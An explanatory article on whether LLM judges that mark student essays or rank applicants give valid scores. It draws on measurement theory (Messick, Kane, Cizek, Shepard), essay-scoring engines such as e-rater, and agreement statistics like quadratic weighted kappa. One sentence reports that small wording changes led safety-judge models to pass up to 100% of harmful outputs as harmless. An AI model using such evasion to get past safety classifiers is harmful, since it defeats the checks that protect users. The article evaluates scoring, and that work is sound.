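# Validity and consequences when language-model judges score people

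## Machine judges, high-stakes decisions and the meaning of validity

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted or fine-tuned to give a score, ranking or verdict on a piece of work or a person's record. Universities are trying out such judges on student essays, and employers use them to rank job applicants. Educational measurement, the field that studies how to design tests and interpret their results, treats validity as the central question about any such score. Validity is how far evidence and theory support interpreting the score in a particular way and using it for a particular purpose.

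The stakes of a machine-generated score depend on its purpose. Suppose a student writes 2,000 words on the causes of the First World War and pastes them into a writing tool along with the department's rubric (the written criteria for each grade). The tool returns an estimated mark of 62 out of 100 and a comment that one section lacks sources. She adds the sources and submits the essay. Grammarly's *AI Grader user guide* describes a similar tool, which shows a predicted grade beside suggestions for improvement, and warns students not to take the grade as final or as a direct prediction of their professor's. Now suppose the university runs the same model, with the same rubric, over the same essay and enters 62 as her mark for the course. That mark counts towards her degree, and she has no further draft in which to correct an error. This is a high-stakes use, meaning one that materially affects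 someone's grade, qualification, job, residence or institution.

Suppose too that the essay deserved a 55. Inflated marks are plausible. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports researchers' conclusion that language models do not reliably indicate how well a student has performed. If the inflated mark is only a hint, the student skips an evening of revision that she would otherwise have done. If it is a degree mark, it can lift her above classmates who wrote better essays, and a degree mark that is too low can lose her a place or a job.

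Some universities already treat summative and formative uses of AI differently. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment, which counts towards a result, but permits approved AI tools for formative assessment and feedback, which help a student improve. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate work if they review the output and remain responsible for the academic judgement, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*.

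### What an LLM judge takes in and returns

The user of an LLM judge sends it a prompt containing the response to be scored, instructions and usually a rubric. The prompt may also include example responses with their correct scores. Researchers call the method zero-shot when the prompt has no examples, one-shot when it has one and few-shot when it has two or three (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025, *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*). These examples don't change the model itself, whereas fine-tuning uses a larger set of scored responses to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

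A judge can score one item at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list. Essay marking usually calls for scoring one item at a time, while a recruiter with two hundred applications may want a ranking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible outputs: the result, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the work.

Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, that the steps an AI system reports as its reasoning do not necessarily match the process that produced its answer. This hardly matters to a student revising a draft. If her essay does lack sources, a comment saying so is useful even if the missing sources did not affect her mark of 62. But if she appeals against her degree mark, she needs to know what actually lowered it.

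### Four kinds of scorer

Machines scored essays long before prompted language models did, and much of the evidence on machine scoring concerns those older systems. Casabianca and colleagues, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS, arrange scoring methods by how open they are to inspection, from human rating to prompted language models.

Human raters learn to apply a rubric, typically by studying sample responses and passing a qualifying check, and supervisors can monitor their marks afterward. Scoring a long essay, unlike scoring a one-word answer, draws on the rater's subject knowledge and experience. Raters can explain their marks when asked, although psychological research gives good reason to doubt that people can fully report how they make decisions.

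A scoring engine built on hand-made features measures properties of the text that specialists have chosen and programmed, such as grammar, mechanics and development. A statistical model, often a simple one, then combines these measures to predict the score a human would give. An expert can trace which features raised or lowered a score. The designers also decide whether to include a feature such as essay length, which may improve agreement with human scores while having little to do with good writing.

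The model trained on human scores has the same target but learns its own features. Developers may use marked essays to train a neural network from scratch or to fine-tune an existing language model, such as Google's BERT. Even the designers cannot easily follow how the model turns an essay into a mark.

A prompted language model receives the rubric and the essay and returns a score, with no training on human marks for the task. Casabianca and colleagues stress that such a model has no explicit connection to human ratings. Its agreement with a lecturer's marks therefore has to be tested. Its appeal is that one system can mark many tasks. This matters a good deal in England, where high-stakes exams seldom reuse questions, so boards rarely have marked answers to train a model on in advance.

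| Scorer | Can an expert trace how the mark arose? | Does it learn to predict human scores? | Does the same essay always get the same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Partly, through the rater's own account | No, the rater learns to apply a rubric | No |
| Engine built on hand-made features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on human scores | No | Yes | Yes for a purpose-built network; not necessarily for a fine-tuned language model |
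| Prompted language model | No | No | Not necessarily |

The entries for the machine scorers follow Williamson, who also separates their likely sources of bias. Any system that learns from human marks can learn the markers' prejudices. A prompted model avoids this risk, but it may carry biases from the general text it was trained on, which the university can neither list in full nor control. Language models fine-tuned on human marks run both risks. They are also LLM judges, so a finding about "LLM judges" may not apply to a model that a university has only prompted.

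### Constructs and errors

A score's construct is the quality it should measure. For the history essay, this might be the ability to build an argument about the past from evidence. A rubric is an attempt to put the construct into words, and two departments may reasonably disagree about whether the construct should include qualities such as elegant prose.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct being measured. Essay length is a source of it if longer essays get higher marks regardless of the quality of their argument, and so is handwriting if it affects marks meant for content. It can lower scores, as when a student writing in her second language loses history marks for unidiomatic phrasing, or raise them, as when a classmate gains marks with memorised stock phrases. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the construct. Spelling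 matters little to historical reasoning but a lot to written English. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the matter "tricky and contentious".

Scores can also fail to reflect important parts of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation. A scorer that responds to grammar, vocabulary and paragraphing, but not to whether the claims are true or follow from the evidence, would give a fluent essay that cites an invented treaty the same mark as a sound one.

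An experiment with current models suggests that this failure is easy to overlook. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Human annotators determined which edits changed the right verdict. The researchers compared the judges at settings where each gave the same verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits, such as changes of tone. On average, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right verdict. The judges were better at detecting when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim firmer. The test used scientific claims rather than student essays, but changing "may have contributed to the war" to "caused the war" in a history essay is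 much the same kind of edit.

Reliability concerns the consistency of marks. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, it is a ratio:

reliability = true-score variance ÷ observed-score variance

If the marks on a set of history essays have a variance of 100, and 80 of that reflects stable differences between candidates, reliability is 0.8. The remaining 20 is noise, such as a marker's tiredness or a model's run-to-run variation. A candidate's "true score" is only the average they would get over endless repetitions, so it includes any steady bonus for length. A program that marked essays only by counting words would return the same marks every time but would measure almost nothing about historical argument.

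Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on agreement with themselves across repeated runs. Yet their choices between two answers depended heavily on which answer came first, so running them again would reproduce the error. For Qwen, the split between the two positions was 19 percentage points away from even.

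Comparing the machine with a human marker does not establish that its scores are valid either. We can speak of a marker's accuracy when a question has one correct answer. But a long essay may have a range of legitimate marks, and even the senior examiner's mark is an expert opinion. Williamson therefore prefers to speak of agreement in such cases. A scorer that predicts human marks well has learned to predict opinions, including any mistakes that the markers share.

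### Why validity needs a named use

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gives the most widely used definition of validity. The 2014 edition defines it as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published the *Standards* since 1966 jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association. The three organisations announced the committee that is now revising it in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

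Under this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and it applies to a particular interpretation and use of scores, although everyday speech applies it to the test. Shepard (2016) defends treating interpretation and use as a single idea, against those who would make them separate steps. Calling a model "a valid judge of essays" is therefore incomplete without specifying which quality it judges, whose essays it scores, and what decision the scores will inform.

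The evidence needed to justify the history essay's score depends on how the score is used. To justify the score and comment as a study hint, the tool's maker would need evidence that the comments pick out real weaknesses and that students who act on them write better drafts. A mark that is a few points off does little damage, because the student can ignore it and a lecturer will mark the essay later. To justify the same score as a degree mark, the university would have to support a longer chain of claims, which measurement specialists call a validity argument. The score must reflect historical argument rather than length or dialect. A second run, or a second examiner, must produce nearly the same mark. A 62 must mean the same on every question and for every group of students, and marks close to a grade boundary must be precise enough to put students on the right side of it.

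Evidence that a tool gives students helpful feedback does little to show that its marks are fit for high-stakes decisions. Students might improve steadily with a tool whose marks were all ten points too high. Conversely, a scorer that gave accurate marks but no comments could suit the examination office and be nearly useless to someone revising a draft. Higher stakes therefore require more evidence, and a new purpose often requires a different kind. Williamson adds that the evidence must be stronger when the machine has more influence on the result, so a model that sets the mark alone needs stronger support than one that flags human marks for a second look.

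### Judges built to compare AI systems

LLM judges came from chatbot evaluation, not educational testing. Norman and colleagues trace them to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects from 2023. Developers had thousands of free-text answers to evaluate and too few people to read them, so they asked a strong language model which of two answers was better. This became the dominant way to evaluate language models. A wrong verdict in that setting may mislead a developer about which system is better, but nobody loses a grade or a job because of it. Random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but they do not for a student who gets one mark.

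Chehbouni and colleagues argue that, even for this purpose, LLM judges were adopted faster than the evidence justified. Their position paper, which is based on a selective reading of the literature, questions four assumptions: that LLM judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, can scale, and are cheap.

The case for using LLM judges in place of human raters rests mostly on correlation with human ratings, which are often questionable themselves. SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human scores, has been a common benchmark. Its human annotators rated "fluency" on a five-point scale while viewing five summaries at once. Of three papers that tested LLM judges on it, one kept the original definition of fluency but confused the term with a speech disorder, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. Their scales ranged from three points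 to a hundred. It is hard to tell what a correlation between such scores measures. Universities would face a similar problem whenever lecturers interpret a rubric differently.

On capability, the paper cites evidence that models often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they conflate separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Judges can also be easy to fool. In one study, small wording changes led safety judges, models that screen text for harmful content, to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

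Some of this evidence is dated. Earlier work found that judges strongly favoured longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in the 21 models they tested, with every correlation below 0.011. They used a single rubric for comparing pairs of answers, so the result may not hold for essays that a model marks one by one. The objection about human ratings applies to every generation of model.

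Developers increasingly use related models to write training data, train new systems and judge the results. This is a problem because several studies have found that judges give inflated scores to text from their own model family. An essay that a student drafted with the same model that marks it could also get an inflated score, though those studies did not test essays.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges are generally cheaper than human annotators, but they object that the usual comparison omits the annotators who lose work, the energy and water that the models consume, and the chance that the judges reproduce social prejudice. They want this last risk investigated before any high-stakes use. They discuss all three effects under the heading of "consequential validity", a term that measurement theorists dispute.

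## Whether the effects of using a score are part of its validity

Chehbouni and colleagues use "consequential validity" to cover both effects that can change a mark and effects that have no bearing on what it means. A judge's prejudice may have changed a student's mark of 62, but the loss of an annotation job doesn't affect how that mark should be interpreted. Measurement theorists have argued for decades about whether validity should include both kinds of effect.

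Much of the argument concerns the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick, who warned against treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity and made social consequences one aspect of a single concept of validity.

### Messick's unified theory

The older theory divided validity into three types. Content validity meant that the questions covered the subject, criterion validity meant that scores correlated with an outcome such as later job performance, and construct validity meant that scores reflected a theoretical quality such as intelligence. A test maker could offer one type in place of another. In a 1989 handbook chapter and a shorter 1995 article, Messick included all three in construct validity. In his account, every kind of evidence bears on one overall judgement, which covers both how people interpret scores and how they act on them.

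Messick organised this judgement with two distinctions. People interpret a score ("she argues well about the past") and they also use it ("she may write a dissertation"). They can justify either step by evidence about what the score means, or by examining the values and effects involved. Crossing the two distinctions gives a two-by-two matrix:

| Basis of justification | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
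|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and usefulness in the setting |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus the values that the interpretation carries | All of the above, plus social consequences |

For a history essay, the top left cell calls for evidence that marks reflect historical argument. The top right also calls for evidence that historical argument matters for the decision at hand and that the benefits of marking this way exceed the costs. The bottom left concerns values, including those implied by the construct's name. If the department calls the quality "historical reasoning" rather than "essay writing", a low mark becomes a judgment of the student's thinking. The bottom right concerns what happens to students. Messick suggested comparing the proposed use with alternatives, such as portfolios instead of exams or training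 instead of selection. Construct validity appears in all four cells, so a department can't justify marks that don't reflect historical argument by showing that students are happy.

Messick also listed six aspects of construct validity. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks cover the important parts of the construct, which an exam on a single decade might not. The substantive aspect concerns whether students do the thinking the examiners want to see, which a student who reproduces a memorised essay does not. The structural aspect concerns whether the scoring rule fits the construct. If an LLM judge adds up marks for four criteria, a student can make up for missing evidence with elegant paragraphs, which historians may find unacceptable.

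The generalisability aspect concerns whether a score keeps its meaning across tasks, occasions, markers and groups. The external aspect concerns how the score relates to other measures. For example, essay marks should correlate more strongly with performance in history seminars than with typing speed. The consequential aspect covers the values behind an interpretation and the intended and unintended effects of using the score, in the short and long term. Messick did not require every form of evidence in every case, but anyone who leaves out one of the six aspects should justify leaving it out.

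### When a harmful effect counts against validity

Messick held that a harmful effect counts against a test's validity only when it comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If an accurate description of people has unwelcome effects, he considered that a problem of social policy. The bottom row of the matrix therefore does not imply that any bad outcome makes a test invalid.

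If students who learned English as a second language average 56 on their history essays and other students average 61, the gap alone does not show whether the marks are valid. The second-language students may have had less training in building arguments from sources, in which case the marks are right and the department needs to teach that skill. The judge may instead be deducting marks for unidiomatic phrasing that the rubric does not mention, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Or it may give no credit for something these students do well, such as drawing on sources in other languages. If the department counts that as historical skill, the marks underrepresent the construct.

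The department can test whether phrasing explains the gap by having editors put a sample of the essays into idiomatic English, without changing the arguments, and running the judge on both versions. If the average rises from 56 to 60, the judge was giving these students lower scores because of their phrasing. If it stays at 56, phrasing does not explain the gap. Equal averages between the groups would not show that the judge is fair, because an undeserved bonus for something else can hide a penalty for phrasing.

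Even opponents of Messick's theory accept that effects can expose an error of this kind. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, recounts an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion, in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. The line stood so close to the packers that the men, whose arms were longer on average, had too little room to work quickly. The men failed more often, which showed that arm length was affecting a score meant to measure packing speed. Cizek regards such cases as rare and notes that the scores correctly showed who packed faster under those conditions.

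### Kane's argument, step by step

Messick's aspects list what a university should consider, but not where it should begin. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist at ETS, set out in 1992 how to build and test a validity argument, and developed the approach at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, identifies four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications (the step to a decision). It recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions.

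An LLM judge has marked the student's essay on the causes of the First World War at 62. Suppose her department lets students with 60 or more write a dissertation and sends everyone else to a remedial course in essay writing.

**Scoring.** Getting from the essay to a mark of 62 involves assuming that the judge applied the department's rubric and that nothing else affected the mark. Historians could refute this by adding an invented treaty to the essay and finding that it still gets 62, or by adding 300 words of repetition and finding that the mark rises to 66. The failures that Chen and colleagues found in LLM judges are a good reason to run these tests early.

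**Generalisation.** The department next treats the 62 as typical of what she would get on essays of this kind. It assumes that the choice of question, the day and the run of the model made little difference. That assumption is wrong if three runs on the same essay give 62, 55 and 68. It is also wrong if a perfectly repeatable judge gives her 62 on the First World War, 48 on the French Revolution and 70 on decolonisation. Averaging several runs reduces the first problem, but only more essays can reveal the second, and cheap machine marking does not give students more time to write them. Messick noted that long tasks force a choice between depth and breadth, because students have time for only a few.

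The department extrapolates from a student's exam essay to how she will handle an archive and a long project, which assumes that exam essays and dissertations draw on much the same ability. It could check this with students who wrote dissertations before the 60 rule came in. If the judge's marks on their essays bore little relation to historians' assessments of their dissertations, the assumption would fail. The dissertations need an independent marker because, if the same model marked both, its errors could by themselves produce agreement. The extrapolation would also fail for any student whose essay a chatbot had written, however accurately the judge had marked it.

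**Decision.** Finally, the department assumes that students with 60 or more are better off writing a dissertation and that the others are better off in the remedial course. This is a claim about the two courses as much as about the marks. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) recounts Kane's example of a test that placed college students in either calculus or remedial algebra. The case for the test assumed that calculus requires algebra, that the test covered the relevant skills, and that the remedial course taught them. It also assumed that high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. If the course would help them too, the college should teach algebra to everyone instead of sorting students by score.

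The history department could test its rule by randomly choosing half of the students with marks between 50 and 59 and letting them write dissertations. If that half did better than the half who took the remedial course, the decision step would fail for students in this range even if every mark were accurate.

Strong evidence for one step of an argument does not make up for a weakness in another. Kane applied this principle to the effects of testing, arguing that harmful consequences can make a use of a score unacceptable without invalidating the interpretation it rests on, and that validating the interpretation does not validate the use. Messick thought Kane's approach was helpful but worried that people would leave assumptions out of their arguments. Kane, for instance, did not examine in his algebra example whether a single total score would let strength in some skills hide weakness in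 others.

### The case for a narrower meaning

Critics of Messick's theory rarely deny that the effects of testing matter. James Popham argued in 1997 that the effects deserve attention but should not be treated as part of validity. William Mehrens took a similar view in the same year, with a medical example that Cizek quotes. A man's blood test shows a raised level of PSA, a protein associated with prostate cancer. If surgery then leaves him worse off, that doesn't make the reading a less accurate sign of cancer. A health service deciding whether to screen every man over fifty does have to consider the effects of treatment, but Mehrens could reply that it is then judging a screening policy, not a blood test.

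Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Shepard reports that they described this concept as "stripped of all excess baggage". They accepted that calling a test valid in this sense does not imply that it is reliable, predicts anything or is free of bias.

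For the history essay, the definition requires better historical argument to cause higher marks. A high correlation between the judge's marks and lecturers' marks would not establish this, because both might respond to fluency. Shepard also distrusts correlations alone, but objects that scores have more than one cause. Results on an intelligence test, for example, may depend on both intelligence and practice with similar questions. In Shepard's view, the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores, which does not happen in social science. If a judge rewarded argument a little and idiom a lot, Borsboom and colleagues could investigate its bias separately, but a university told that the judge was "valid" would have learned very little about whether to use it.

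Cizek's more moderate proposal reserves "validation" for what scores mean and calls the defence of a particular use "justification". For a biology exam at the end of a school course, whether scores reflect mastery of biology is a matter for validation, and whether a state should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail is a matter for justification. Evidence about one cannot replace evidence about the other. Showing that the exam led more pupils to stay in school would not show that it matched the biology curriculum, and even a perfect match would not show that pupils who fail should be denied diplomas. Cizek thinks this is why nobody has produced the single integrated judgement that Messick called for.

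Cizek separates what a score means from whether its use is justified, but he considers both important. He says that score meaning is necessary but never sufficient to justify a use. He wants justification to draw also on evidence about consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness, using methods from programme evaluation, the field that assesses whether public programmes achieve their aims. He complains that the loudest and best-funded voices now too often decide which uses of a test are legitimate.

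### The case for keeping use inside validity

Shepard replied in the same journal that test designers start from an intended use, so it makes little sense to ignore that use when evaluating the test. A mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof may make a lesson more interesting in Colorado, but would be unfair in a test that compares pupils there with pupils in Florida. Even the evidence that Cizek assigns to score meaning depends on the purpose. To check whether a test's content matches the curriculum, someone must choose a curriculum. A district tracking progress towards new standards needs to compare the test with the new curriculum, while a school awarding diplomas to pupils taught under the old standards needs to use the old one.

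This is a good argument for considering a score's intended use when validating it, but it is weaker support for treating a decision's effects as part of validity. Cizek could let the intended use guide the study of what the score means and still examine the decision's effects separately.

Shepard's argument about language bears more directly on effects. Measurement specialists gave the ordinary word "valid" a technical meaning and taught courts, employers and school officials to rely on it. Those audiences take the word to mean something like "adequate for its purpose". In Shepard's view, it would be a bait and switch to assure them that a test is valid after establishing only that some attribute affects the scores. A university that buys an LLM judge could easily be misled in this way if the seller called the judge valid after checking only what its marks measure.

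American disputes over intelligence testing helped to bring the use of scores into the definition of validity. In 1972 a California court issued an injunction against using IQ tests to place black pupils in classes for children then labelled "educable mentally retarded". The school district claimed that black children with scores below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. The judge accepted that wrongly placed children suffered lasting injury from a dead-end curriculum and from ridicule. A National Research Council panel, whose leaders included Messick, later examined why minority children and boys were overrepresented in such classes. The panel also considered why this imbalance was a problem, and reviewed research on the harm done by labelling and the poor teaching in separate classes. In 1982 it concluded that assessments should help to match children with teaching that works for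 them. Shepard infers that even an accurate measure of a child's current abilities is not valid for placement if the placement does not benefit the child.

The wider definition requires a lot of work. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, published by the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, warns that a full treatment of consequences would demand "monumental effort", especially if it extended to unintended ones. Shepard answers that Kane's method sets priorities, and that validators can start with harms already known from similar tests rather than investigate every possible side effect. She also excludes some practical matters from validity, such as whether a school can afford computers, but she includes whether unfamiliarity with the computer hides a pupil's writing ability. Cizek finds the integrated judgement missing, but Shepard looks for it in programmes of research,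 such as the panel's work on special education, rather than in a single publication.

Suzanne Lane and Scott Marion also defend the wider view. They wrote the validity chapter in the fifth edition of NCME's *Educational Measurement*, the handbook whose third edition included Messick's chapter. Marion's Center for Assessment post *Face It* summarises their position that the consequences of testing are central to evaluating validity. It applies this to "through-year" assessments, which more than a dozen US states were considering, designing or introducing. Pupils take these tests several times a year. The results contribute to an official end-of-year judgement and, in most designs, are also meant to guide teaching. Marion wants evidence that the results are detailed enough to guide lessons, that teachers can interpret them, and that the tests don't divert lesson time to test practice. These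 claims are about the tests' effects, and without them there would be little reason to prefer the new tests to the old.

### An accurate mark put to harmful use

In the history department, a classmate of the student with 62 received a 55. Suppose the judge's marks have passed every check on scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, so that 55 accurately reflects how well he argues about the past. The department then runs its trial and finds that students with marks in the fifties do well when they write dissertations, while those in the remedial course learn little and are more likely to drop out.

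Everyone in the dispute could tell the department to abandon its rule. Borsboom and colleagues could say that the marks are valid but the policy is bad. Cizek would say that the interpretation is valid but the use is not justified. Kane would reject the decision but keep the three earlier inferences. Shepard would say that the marks are not valid for assigning students to the remedial course, though they may be valid for other purposes.

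Both camps can find support in Messick's theory. The harm does not come from any flaw in the marks, so under the rule about tracing effects to their source, it is a matter of social policy. But Messick's matrix also requires evidence that the marks are useful for the purpose, and the trial found that they are not. Shepard came to think that the matrix was a mistake, because its rows and columns encouraged readers to separate what Messick wanted to unite.

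The choice of definition matters more when someone has to pay for the trial. On Cizek's account, a company that sells the judge can finish validation once it has shown that the marks reflect historical argument, but somebody must still justify the 60 rule. Cizek addresses both developers and users but does not say how they should divide this work. Much of it would probably fall to the department, which wrote the rule and knows what became of its students. The danger is that the company publishes a reassuring validity report and nobody reports on whether the rule is justified.

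Marion assigns the duty to whoever makes the claim: "If you claim it, you need to evaluate it." If the company advertises its judge as a way to find students who need remedial teaching, it must show that these students benefit. If the company sold the judge only as a source of feedback on drafts, and the department invented the placement rule, the department must show this. *Social Consequences of Educational Measures*, a commentary on Messick's 1995 article, similarly holds that developers validate an assessment for specific purposes, while users share responsibility for any new use.

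Prompted language models complicate this division because the model's developer often did not make the test. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may have made no claims about history essays. A lecturer who writes the prompt, supplies the rubric and sets the cutoff at 60 has built the test as well as used it. The department must then provide evidence about what its marks mean and how its cutoff rule affects students, whichever definition of validity it prefers.

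## How essay-scoring engines work, and what agreement with human raters shows

A history department that wants evidence about its LLM judge will probably start by comparing the judge's marks with its historians' marks. Developers of essay-scoring engines have relied on the same comparison for sixty years. Most of these engines learn to predict human scores, so agreement with human raters is what their developers design them to achieve. This agreement bears mainly on the first step of Kane's argument, from the essay to the mark, and it can mislead even there.

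### Page's countable proxies

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He did not try to make a computer judge essays as a teacher does, because teachers could not describe their own judgement precisely enough to program it. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, quote the 1966 paper in which he settled for "the correlates of these true characteristics". In that paper, 32 features of 276 high school essays together gave a correlation of .65 with the average human score. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern.)

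Page invented two words for the distinction. A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page described a trial with 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers rated each essay, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes. Average word length had a correlation of .51 with the teachers' ratings, the number of commas .34, essay length .32, spelling errors −.21, and the presence of a title only .04. Suitably weighted, the 30 proxes together had a correlation of .71 with the ratings.

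Page also used the weights from one set of 138 essays to score another 138. He printed the correlations between five judges, four humans and the computer, and invited readers to guess which judge was the computer. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and the computer's did not stand out from the humans'.

Page had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits. The same 30 proxies predicted ratings of creativity (.71) about as well as ratings of mechanics such as punctuation (.69), although some critics had expected the computer to fail on creativity. This is probably because the pupils whom teachers found creative also tended to use longer words and make fewer errors, not because commas and word lengths measure creativity. If so, the proxies would not detect creativity in a pupil who wrote in short, plain words.

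The project then lay idle for decades because pupils wrote by hand and personal computers did not exist. By the time Education Week (1995) interviewed Page, large American tests were adding essays and typically using two people to read each one, so there was a market for a machine that could replace a reader.

### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

ETS has used its engine, e-rater, since 1999. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) explains how the first version worked. For each essay question, developers needed human-scored sample essays at every score level. E-rater could extract 50 to 60 features from each essay. Some described sentence structure, such as the number of subordinate clauses. Others tracked organisation through cue words like "in conclusion", or compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays at each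 score level.

A statistical procedure then kept the features that best predicted the readers' scores, usually 8 to 12 of them, and gave each a weight:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the value of a feature, each b is that feature's weight, and b₀ is a constant. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and human scores across the sample essays. The engine then rounds the prediction to a whole number from 0 to 6.

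Suppose a formula with invented weights scores answers to a history question as 0.4 + 0.5 × vocabulary match + 0.2 × cue words per 100 words + 0.16 × subordinate clauses per 100 words. If an essay's vocabulary most resembles that of essays scored 4, and it has 3 cue words and 5 subordinate clauses per 100 words, it gets 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 3.8, which E-rater would report as a 4. The vocabulary match depends on which words appear, not on what the writer says. An essay that wrongly says Serbia sent Austria-Hungary an ultimatum in 1914 can contain the same words as one that correctly says Austria-Hungary sent it to Serbia.

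Developers ran the regression separately for each question, so the features and their weights changed from one question to the next. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett criticised such engines for combining features by statistics alone, with only loose links to any theory of good writing. A feature could raise scores on one question and lower them on another.

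*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) presented a redesign that met some of these objections. The second version used the same ten features for every question. Four were rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measured the general level of vocabulary, and two compared the essay's words with those of scored essays on the same question. The other two were "organisation" and "development". Organisation measured how far an essay fell short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion, with no credit for a fourth point. Development was the average length of those parts. Experts could set the features' weights instead of leaving them to regression.

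E-rater then took a weighted average of the features, W, and rescaled it:

machine score = human mean + human standard deviation × (W − mean of W) ÷ standard deviation of W

Regression predictions bunch towards the middle. Rescaling gives the machine's scores the same standard deviation (spread around the mean) as a human rater's. Attali and Burstein noted that machine scores with a narrower spread would generally agree better with human scores, but they wanted the wider spread because the machine would often serve as a second rater beside a human.

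They also tried to keep the features fairly independent of essay length, such as by dividing errors by the number of words. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that length still affected scores through organisation and development, which generally carried the largest weights. The number of parts in an essay multiplied by their average length roughly equals the essay's length. Perelman cites a later ETS study that found a simple word count could replace both features.

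### Quadratic weighted kappa

The easiest way to compare machine and human scores is to count how often they match. But if both scorers give nearly everyone a 3, they will match often by luck, and a simple count treats a miss by one point like a miss by three. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from the human and j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the machine had assigned the same set of scores at random. It equals the human total for i times the machine total for j, divided by the number of essays. Squaring the difference between the two scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

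Suppose a historian and a machine each score 20 essays from 1 to 3:

| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Historian gives 1** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Historian gives 2** | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| **Historian gives 3** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The historian and the machine give the same score to 14 essays, or 70%. On the other six, their scores differ by one point, so the top sum is 6. The bottom sum uses the number of essays expected in each cell by chance. For a 1 from the historian and a 2 from the machine, that number is 6 × 10 ÷ 20 = 3, which adds 3 to the sum. For a 1 from the historian and a 3 from the machine, it is 1.5, which adds 1.5 × 4 = 6 because a two-point difference has a weight of 4. The total over all cells is 22, so QWK is 1 − 6/22 = .73.

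If the machine had given a 3 instead of a 2 to one of the essays that the historian scored 1, their scores would still match on 70% of the essays, but QWK would fall to .61.

Testing organisations commonly judge such figures by criteria from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists three of them. The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least .70. The loss in QWK, compared with the agreement between two human raters, should be less than .10. The machine's mean should differ from the human mean by less than .15 standard deviations. If two historians reach a QWK of .80 with each other, the machine in the example passes all three tests, because its QWK is .73, the loss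 is .07, and both means are 2.0.

These are modest demands. The .70 threshold was chosen because a correlation of that size, squared, accounts for about half of the variation in scores, so the other half can come from something else. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machine scores that complement human ones in high-stakes tests, so they are weak support for a judge that marks alone. Their framework also calls for evidence beyond agreement, including how scores relate to independent measures, whether they hold up across tasks, and how they affect particular groups. Agreement is the easiest evidence to compute, and it remains standard. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) checked the engine for the state's school tests with exact agreement, QWK and standardised mean differences.

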